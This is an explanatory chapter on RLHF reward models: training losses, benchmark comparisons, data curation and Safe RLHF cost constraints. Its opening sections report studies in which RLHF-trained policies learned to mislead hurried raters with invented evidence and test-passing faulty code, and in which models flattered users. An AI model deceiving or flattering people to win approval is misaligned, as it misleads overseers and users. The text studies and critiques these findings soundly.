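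A rater with three minutes and a long document sees only part of what matters. Wen and colleagues tested whether policies trained with RLHF learn to exploit this. In their main task, a policy read a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

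Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%, though the reward there came from two simple tests rather than a learned model. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since raters earned more for correct judgements and spent at least as long on the trained policy's outputs. The trained policy's errors were harder to detect because it invented more plausible evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the raters' tests.

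These results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they first appear. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts, that the stories were cut off after a few hundred tokens during training. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward arguments only for sounding correct.

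The critics reran the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes, with full stories, a newer base model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They then shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer base model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text explains only part of the original result. They did not repeat the study with human raters.

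Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that many companies also train on shortened inputs, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check long articles either. But the raters in their study had the story, so the reward model had less information than the people whose judgement it stood in for. The human results still show that a policy trained against a poorly informed reward model can become better at fooling people in a hurry, but not that this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need.

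### Approval of flattery

A rater who has all the relevant facts can still favour a response for a bad reason, such as that it agrees with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked in HH-RLHF for the origins of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and used the results to predict which response raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped a response win. This analysis made human ratings a leading explanation for sycophancy in chatbots.

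It did not separate agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did so for three datasets. A language model graded how far each response endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

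| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because it appears where the user is right. The bottom row, on mistaken moral claims, is more worrying. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with these claims, while Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavoured it, so it is hard to maintain that people in general reward flattery. Even harmless agreement can cause trouble later, because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims may learn to associate agreement itself with reward and could then agree with false claims.

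People's ratings of advice about their own lives are less reassuring. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being a person in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where other users had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

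After the real conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot judged themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. Yet across the experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to return for advice. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". They seem to have believed they were rewarding sound advice, so telling raters to ignore flattery may not help much if they don't recognise it.

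The experiments measured intentions rather than what people later did, and had no neutral reply for comparison. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to hold their ground. The imagined disputes don't have that weakness, and they showed larger effects.

The difference between these studies may come partly from who gave the ratings. Participants discussing their own quarrels had a stake in the verdict, unlike the Reddit users who had judged the original disputes. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make a similar distinction between users and hired raters. They accept that optimising for users' approval has already misled people in commercial products. The best-known example is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. But they doubt that hired raters' labels create as much pressure to mislead. If they are right, choosing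 raters is awkward for developers, because users know best what they meant by a prompt but are also the people a reply can flatter.

### Preferences and values

Philosophers have a more general objection to treating ratings as a record of human values. A preference ranks the options a person faces at a particular moment. A value is a standard for judging options, and it can count against the person's own preferences. Smokers can want a cigarette and also wish they didn't. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may prefer a model's reply that takes their side and still believe that people should own up to their mistakes. Their rating of that reply records the preference but not the belief, so a reward model trained on it gets no information about the belief.

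The experiments by Cheng and colleagues fit this description, since people gave higher ratings to conversations that left them less willing to make amends. The experiments support the objection only if the participants care about making amends, or would on reflection. The researchers collected the ratings just after the conversation and did not ask whether people stood by them later. The sustainability result in Community Alignment illustrates another way ratings can differ from what people value. Raters can hold a value and still vote against every response that mentions it, because they are judging whether each response suits the prompt.

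One reply is that this is an argument against hasty ratings, and that better ones can come closer to people's values. Any evidence of what people value has to come from what they say or do, and ratings can be made with more or less care. Researchers can write guidelines that ask raters which answer is fair or accurate instead of which they like, and can give them time to check claims and reconsider a first reaction. On this view, a person's values are close to the preferences they would have if they were well informed and had thought the matter through, and a careful rating is an estimate of those preferences.

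For questions of fact, the evidence favours the reply. The depth lines in the grasping experiment gave raters the information they lacked, and the problem went away. The reading task used by Wen and colleagues also suggests that time matters. Its answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Single raters with three minutes were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, when random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the key treats the groups' answers as correct by definition and combines several people's judgments, but a reader who has time for the whole passage plainly has an advantage.

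The evidence on flattery is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the low preference for agreement in Community Alignment partly to its ratings being collected from people in five countries, with explicit attention to values. But the four responses to each prompt also came from a single model, and in 70% of comparisons the two responses were equally agreeable, which gave raters fewer chances to reward flattery. In the same dataset, Movva and colleagues found that raters favoured responses that framed things optimistically and left out criticism. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would randomly assign the same pairs to quick and careful rating, then ask people weeks later which choices they still endorsed.

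Guidelines can also introduce errors. OpenAI's instruction to reward humility, for example, seems to have produced an evasive answer about a cannonball and a pumpkin. Asking voters to reflect would probably change few of the LMArena votes against refusals. The voters who wanted harmful content and got it were not obviously confused or flattered, and the main objection to their preference is that it could harm other people. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels, they replaced the voters' judgement with their own rather than recovering what the voters really wanted. A guideline that tells raters to favour refusals in such cases makes the same substitution before the rating. Most people may well agree with that decision, but the label then reflects the values of whoever wrote the guideline.

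## Training a reward model on the ratings

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens and computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The new final layer that turns a base model into a reward model multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the score.

The reward models that Wang and colleagues trained for HelpSteer2-Preference compute the score from the hidden state of a token that marks the end of the response. Each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so an earlier one could not reflect the whole response. Each hidden state in their base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, has 8,192 numbers, so the new layer that computes the score adds only about 8,000 weights to a network of 70 billion. Most of what the reward model can detect therefore depends on what the base model had already learned.

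### From preferences to a loss

To turn a gap in scores into a probability, the Bradley-Terry model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a positive strength, $e^{r(x,y)}$, and assumes that a rater chooses a response with a probability equal to its share of the total strength:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

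Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the probability of all the choices together is the product of the probabilities of each one. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{w})-r(x_i,y_i^{l})\big)$$

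Here $y_i^{w}$ is the response that the rater preferred in pair $i$ and $y_i^{l}$ is the other one.

Suppose the network scores one response at 2 and another at 1. With a gap of 1, the predicted probability that a rater will choose the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx0.73$. The loss for this pair is $-\ln 0.73\approx0.31$ if the rater chose the first response and $-\ln 0.27\approx1.31$ if the rater chose the second. Equal scores would have given a loss of 0.69 either way.

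Each label pushes the gap between the two scores toward the response the rater chose, with a force equal to the probability that the network gave to the other response. When the gap is 1, the network gives the first response a 73% probability of being chosen. If 73 of 100 raters choose that response, their 73 pushes of 0.27 to widen the gap balance the other raters' 27 pushes of 0.73 to narrow it, so the gap stays at 1. The fitted gap therefore reflects the share of raters who chose each response.

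Most pairs have only one label, so no opposing label on the same pair limits the gap between the two scores. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. The gap is limited mainly because the same weights must also fit thousands of other pairs, including similar ones with the opposite label. If the network trains on the same responses too often, it can memorise individual labels, including mistaken ones. Each response in Ouyang and colleagues' rankings appeared in several pairs, and when they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

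### Reading a single score

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, so adding a constant $c$ to every score for a prompt leaves it unchanged: $(r_1+c)-(r_2+c)=r_1-r_2$. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since raters never compare responses to different prompts. A response that scores −4 on one prompt may therefore be much better for its prompt than a response that scores 3 on another.

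Wang and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model scored RewardBench responses from −33.5 to 2.65, and no score in that range separates good responses from bad. Best-of-N selection still works, because it compares responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is also unaffected in theory, because the best policy rescales its probabilities separately for each prompt. But developers can't safely keep every response above a fixed score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends calibrating the scores before using them as measures of confidence, for example to decide whether a response is safe to show.

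Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the answers written by contractors averaged zero. This gives the scale a reference point, but because the shift is the same for every prompt, it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

### What the formula assumes

The Bradley-Terry formula can also be derived from assumptions about how people choose. Each response has a true quality, a rater perceives that quality plus a random error, and the rater picks whichever response seems better. If the errors are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that the rater picks each response. This derivation assumes that all responses to a prompt lie on one scale of quality, and that raters' errors are independent and have the same spread for every response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward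 from Preferences* (2026) also derives the formula, as a special case of a more general framework that treats rewards as probability distributions.

Scoring every response on a single scale makes the predicted preferences consistent. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each gap in score is 1, so A scores 2 points above C and the formula predicts that 88% will prefer A to C. People's choices aren't always this consistent. Suppose raters compare three holiday plans, and most prefer A to B for its price, B to C for its pace and C to A for its food. If each plan wins its comparison by 73% to 27%, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split every time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that a response gets the same score whatever it is compared with, although a short answer may look fine next to a rambling one but incomplete next to a thorough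 one.

Ties are hard to handle too, because the loss requires a winner for every pair. Equal scores predict that raters will split evenly, but an even split doesn't show whether the raters were indifferent or held strong and opposite values.

The assumption of equally large errors also makes scores measure how much raters agree, not how much the difference matters. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a response to a copy of it with a spelling mistake, and 60% prefer a sound medical answer to a dangerous one that reads better. The fitted gap in score is $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx2.9$ for the spelling and 0.4 for the medical advice, so a policy trained on these scores gains about seven times as much from correcting the spelling as from avoiding the dangerous advice. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so it counts errors that most raters share as quality.

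Training with the wrong formula for how raters choose can make a model less accurate even when every label is informative. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) shows this for a language model that predicts what will happen when a simulated robot pushes an object. A judge compared two candidate outcomes at a time and picked the one closer to what had happened. Before training on these comparisons, the model's estimates of hazards in unfamiliar layouts were off by 2.4 percentage points. Bradley-Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that the simulation never produced in those conditions. With a loss based on the judge's actual rule, the model learned from the same comparisons without this shift. The effect on decisions was smaller, at most about 3 points of utility per decision.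 Chat reward models have a different task, and their developers can't use this remedy because nobody knows the exact rule by which raters choose.

### Other losses

If raters gave absolute scores, developers can train the network to predict them by regression. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the rating, so a prediction of 3.5 for a response rated 3 gives a loss of 0.25. The output then means the same thing for every prompt. In HelpSteer2's training data, for example, helpfulness has five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and a 4 means perfectly helpful. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data, where a fixed threshold is useful. A regression model can also predict several attributes at once, but someone must then decide how much weight to give each.

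When raters recorded how strongly they preferred a response, the loss can take that strength, $m$, into account. A margin loss, which Meta introduced for its Llama 2 models, subtracts $m$ from the score gap before calculating the probability. Wang and colleagues proposed a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by $m$. The table shows the loss when the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other.

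| Loss | Slightly better ($m=1$) | Better ($m=2$) | Much better ($m=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: $-\ln\sigma(\text{gap})$ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Margin: $-\ln\sigma(\text{gap}-m)$ | 0.69 | 1.31 | 2.13 |
| Scaled: $-m\ln\sigma(\text{gap})$ | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

The margin loss requires a certain gap between the scores for each level of preference strength, although nobody has measured how large that gap should be. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a strong preference in the dataset three times. With either loss, the gap between the scores no longer equals the log-odds of the vote.

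Other designs output or use a probability distribution, because a single number does not show how certain the network is. For example, the score for a response unlike anything in the training data gives no indication that it may be less reliable. One common remedy is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Another is to represent the uncertainty inside one model, as *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does. Its network estimates a distribution over the weights of several objectives, such as honesty and helpfulness, from the prompt. It also estimates a distribution over features such as coherence from the prompt and response together. It then samples from each distribution and calculates a score from the two samples. Training still uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

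VRM's developers report that it captures human preferences better than ordinary reward models and has a tighter limit on its error rate, but there are reasons for doubt. They trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, so good predictions there are weak evidence of how people weigh objectives. They also trained the weights to match the attributes on which the preferred response scored highest, but a response can be honest and still be preferred for another reason. The error limit includes a penalty summed over all training examples, so more data does not by itself shrink the limit towards zero.

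More elaborate losses have not reliably beaten the plain Bradley-Terry loss. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared published reward models derived from Google's Gemma-2-27B. A plain Bradley-Terry version averaged 71.2 on seven benchmarks, and every version with a modified loss averaged less. One of these, QRM, which predicts a distribution of rewards, averaged 65.0, though it beat the plain version on RewardBench 2 by 76.7 to 75.3. The researchers caution that this result covers only one family of models.

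### Scores and comparisons on matched data

Comparing regression with Bradley-Terry training fairly is difficult because most datasets contain either scores or comparisons, not both. Wang and colleagues tried converting scores into comparisons in early experiments, but the resulting Bradley-Terry models were weak. For HelpSteer2-Preference, they therefore had the same raters both score and compare the same responses. After filtering, 6,766 preference pairs remained for training. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, either directly or through the helpfulness regression model. The table gives their accuracy on the original RewardBench, in percent.

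| Loss | Starting from Llama | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | – |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained directly from Llama differ by 0.3 points. With RewardBench's 2,985 comparisons, each score has a sampling uncertainty of about half a point, so the two are effectively tied. The scaled loss's 1.2-point lead over the plain loss is more convincing, but while accuracy rose from 80.3% to 83.5% on difficult chat comparisons, it fell from 97.9% to 96.0% on reasoning.

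Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the ratings matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in them. Combining the two formats worked best, probably because each captures something the other misses. They raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1 by extrapolating the change in the weights between the two stages of training. The evidence comes from one base model and a fairly small set of general prompts, so it does not establish whether the findings hold for specialised tasks.

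### Base model, data and number of passes

The choice of base model and training data can matter more than the loss. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models, varying the base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the data). One data mixture, made for the open model Tulu 3, has 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged. The other, from the company Skywork AI, has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table shows the best score on RewardBench 2 for each combination.

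| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | – | – | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after imitation training | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after imitation training | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

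The models in the first four rows all start from the same pretrained network, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in the later training that turned it into an assistant. With both datasets, their scores still range from 64.9 to 72.8. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu. Particular skills also carried over from the base models to the reward models. Reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, reached 71.6 on the mathematics questions, more than the best 70-billion-parameter model. Base models can also pass on their values, which are harder to see in such a test.

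Training on the Skywork and Tulu data together gave the best average score for every base model that was also trained on each dataset separately. With Tulu 3 8B after imitation training as the base, the reward model trained on Skywork data was much better at recognising answers that stay on topic (93.7 against 71.3), and the one trained on Tulu data was much better at judging factual accuracy (74.3 against 62.9). Each figure is the best of several runs, selected by their scores on the benchmark itself, so small differences may be luck.

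Developers have usually trained reward models for one epoch to avoid memorisation. Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch raised the average score in four of the five settings they tested, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. In the fifth, which had the highest learning rate, it dropped from 55.6 to 52.9. A third epoch never improved on the second. Two runs listed with identical settings differed by 0.9 points, so the smallest gain could be noise. The larger gains suggest that one epoch is often too few when the learning rate is low.

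The base model that gives a reward model its best benchmark score can be a bad choice for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train a policy, Tulu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks at the start. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 but raised the policy's average only to 54.5. One based on the policy's own starting model scored 49.8 on the benchmark and raised the average to 60.2. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

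### Curating 26 million pairs

Pooling public preference datasets, which contain tens of millions of pairs, doesn't produce a good reward model. Liu and colleagues trained the same network on each of the popular public datasets and then on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, while the model trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4. They concluded that noisy and contradictory labels were limiting open reward models, and built a two-stage process to select better-labeled pairs from a collection of 40 million.

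The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs.

1. Language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, whether one answer was objectively better, how controversial the choice was, which qualities the user would want and how to judge them.
2. People checked some of the pairs with the help of these notes, a search engine and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Their labels formed the "gold" set.
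3. Language models labelled many more pairs, the "silver" set. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
4. For every gold pair that the reward model got wrong, the researchers looked for eight similar pairs in the unchecked pool. If it was right but gave its answer a probability of only 60%, they looked for four, and at 90% for one. Language models then labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels.

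No people took part in the second stage. The researchers trained another reward model on the gold labels alone. They kept a pair from the remaining pool if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best model from the first stage or the language-model judges. The whole process selected 26 million pairs.

Fewer than 20 people together labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At that pace they would have labelled roughly 100,000 pairs, or less than half a percent of the final dataset. When people later checked samples from the second stage, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter had kept and 92% of the labels that the researchers had reversed because they did not match the filter's output.

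Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models on the selected pairs with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8. It predicted votes from Chatbot Arena with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for the earlier model.

To find out whether quality or quantity explained the improvement, the researchers experimented on an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. The table shows the average benchmark scores after the eighth round of the first stage.

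| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pairs with their original labels | 72.2 |
| Pairs filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Pairs filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage gave no improvement over the small starting dataset, whereas adding curated pairs kept raising the score. In one training run, the 8-billion-parameter model overtook the earlier 70-billion-parameter model after seeing 1.8% of the curated mixture, or about 290,000 pairs. The filters that selected those pairs had learned from the whole curation process, so this result doesn't show that 290,000 labels would have been enough to build the dataset.

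Human labels improved the reward model most when people could research the responses. In a separate test, a reward model that started at 71.0 reached 71.4 after people labelled extra pairs using only the conversation and the two responses. It reached 72.1 when they also had the language models' notes, and 74.2 when they could use search engines and language models to check claims. The sets of pairs in the three conditions differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with, so the first gain could be chance. Since several of the benchmarks test whether a reward model prefers correct answers, much of the improvement probably came from labels that were more accurate, rather than labels that better captured people's taste.

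A dataset's ranking also depends on how developers train on it. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3-Preference and report scores of 82.4% and 73.7% on two public tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Liu and colleagues trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data with their own recipe and got 70.4% and 62.7%. A low score in Liu and colleagues' comparison of public datasets is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is bad.

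The curation favours questions with clear answers. Language models classified about three quarters of the pairs as objective and a similar share as uncontroversial, and information-seeking and coding make up 73% of the collection. Human labellers gave priority to such pairs and discarded any they could not decide. They also had to follow a written guideline for each pair instead of their own preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority views. In early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn superficial cues such as text format. Removing the conflicts avoids that problem but also removes evidence about questions on which people disagree.

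## Using a separate cost model for harm

Raters who must pick the better of two responses have to weigh help against harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns of the legal risks, while the other answers in full and is better organised. The second is more helpful and the first is less harmful, so the choice depends on how each rater privately weighs the two. A reward model trained on such labels learns a blend of those trade-offs, and a middling score could mean that a response is harmless but unhelpful, or helpful but harmful.

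Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, asked crowdworkers about helpfulness and harm separately and trained one model on each set of answers. They also collected overall preferences on responses from their first round of training. Crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time about which response was better overall, 69.0% about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety. When the researchers inspected a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones but under 80% of the overall ones. Asking separate questions therefore helped, but raters still differed a good deal about harm, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

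The two scores also carry different information. In *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset with the same labelling scheme, the helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with whether a response was safe.

### Fixing zero on the cost scale

For each prompt, the policy wrote three to six responses. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared the responses in pairs, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness choices trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The cost model $C$ learned from both the harm comparisons and the safety marks, with the loss

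$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y^{a})-C(x,y^{b})\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_a\,C(x,y^{a})\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_b\,C(x,y^{b})\big)\big]$$

where $y^a$ is the more harmful response in the pair, $y^b$ is the other one, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response marked harmful and $-1$ for one marked safe.

The first term is the usual comparison loss, and the other two fix zero as the line between harmful and harmless. If a harmful response has a cost of 1 and a safe one has a cost of −1, the first term contributes 0.13 to the loss and the others contribute 0.31 each, for a total of 0.75. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the first term at 0.13 but raises the total to 4.15, because the safe response now has a cost of 4, which classifies it as harmful. Dai and colleagues interpret the added terms as comparisons with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is exactly zero. The sign of a cost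 therefore means the same thing for every prompt, unlike the sign of an ordinary reward score.

Both kinds of label were useful. When the researchers used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, training reduced harm much less, perhaps because a classifier does not learn which of two harmful responses is worse. Without the safety marks, the cost would have no zero line to define a limit.

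### A limit on average cost

Dai and colleagues would have liked every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they put the limit on the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, $R$ is the reward model's score and $d$ is a number that developers choose, with larger values making the limit stricter. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a policy can meet it and still produce rare but very harmful responses. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies the limit when $d$ is zero.

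To enforce the limit, the training algorithm raises the combined score $R-\lambda C$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight of harm against helpfulness. It alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, gives the second update as

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which a moving average of the costs exceeds the limit and $\alpha$ is a step size. While the average is too high, $\lambda$ rises and harm weighs more in the next policy update. Once the average falls below the limit, $\lambda$ falls too, and the policy can again gain more from being helpful.

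For example, suppose response A has a reward of 3 and a cost of +1, and response B has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. Their combined scores are $3-\lambda$ and $2+\lambda$, which are equal when $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Multiplier | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 2.25 | A |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Tie |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

If these were the only possible responses, a policy that always gave A would break the limit, and $\lambda$ would rise past 0.5. But a policy that gave each response half the time would have an average cost of zero and an average reward of 2.5. With $d=0$ and no KL penalty, that is the best policy the limit allows, even though half its answers are harmful. Setting $d$ to 0.5 reduces the share of A to a quarter.

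### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that had learned to follow instructions by imitation. They ran three rounds of collecting labels on the latest policy's responses, training new reward and cost models, and training the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they also did red teaming, writing prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and added the successful prompts to the data.

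Crowdworkers marked 53.1% of Alpaca's responses to the researchers' evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.5% for the final model, Beaver-v3. In human ratings, Beaver-v3 also scored higher than Alpaca by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean that people would prefer Beaver-v3 about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Ordinary RLHF on overall preferences from the first round also made the model more helpful, but reduced harm much less.

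Some of this improvement was easy to get, because more than half of Alpaca's answers were harmful. The evaluation prompts covered the same 14 categories as the training labels, and some came from the same red-teaming sessions, though the researchers kept them out of training. All the conversations had a single turn. The results are good evidence that the method reduces the kinds of harm its labels describe, but weaker evidence that it reduces other kinds.

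The final harm rate may make the cost models look more reliable than they were. The first model gave 95.6% of test responses a cost with the correct sign, compared with 84.5% for the second and 85.9% for the third. Each model was tested on data from its own round, so the tests probably became harder as red teaming added difficult prompts and the policy stopped making obvious mistakes.

### Fixed weights, hard limits and switches

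The simplest alternative is to keep the weight on cost fixed throughout training. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still lost to the changing multiplier in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

This doesn't show that a fixed weight must do worse. Once training settles, the multiplier stops changing, and in theory the resulting policy is also the best one for a fixed weight of that size. With a changing multiplier, though, developers don't have to search for this weight again whenever they retrain the reward and cost models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty to enforce the limit, so researchers have not settled on the changing multiplier.

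A hard limit applies to each response separately. In best-of-N selection, for example, developers can discard every response with a cost above zero and then choose the one with the highest reward. Unlike a penalty, this prevents the system from accepting slightly more harm in exchange for slightly more helpfulness. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns of that trade-off for any reinforcement learning that treats safety as a penalty in the reward. But a hard limit depends on the cost model's accuracy, and a model that misjudges a seventh of responses will allow some harmful ones and block some harmless ones.

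For Llama 2, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used only the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the response's safety score was below 0.15, and only the helpfulness score otherwise. Dai and colleagues group Llama 2 with methods that require developers to balance helpfulness and safety by hand. Meta set that balance through the threshold and the tags.

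| Method | Rule | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Subtract a constant multiple of the cost | A for a weight below 0.5, B above it |
| Limit on average cost | Adjust the weight until the average meets the limit | A mixture, with up to half A when $d$ is 0 |
| Hard limit | Discard any response with a cost above 0 | Always B |
| Llama 2's switch | Use safety alone on risky prompts or below a threshold, otherwise helpfulness | B on a risky prompt |

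Because of the switch, a refusal and a careful, useful answer to a risky prompt earn the same reward if the safety model scores them as equally safe, so the reward does not push the policy toward the useful one.

### Guarantees about the limit

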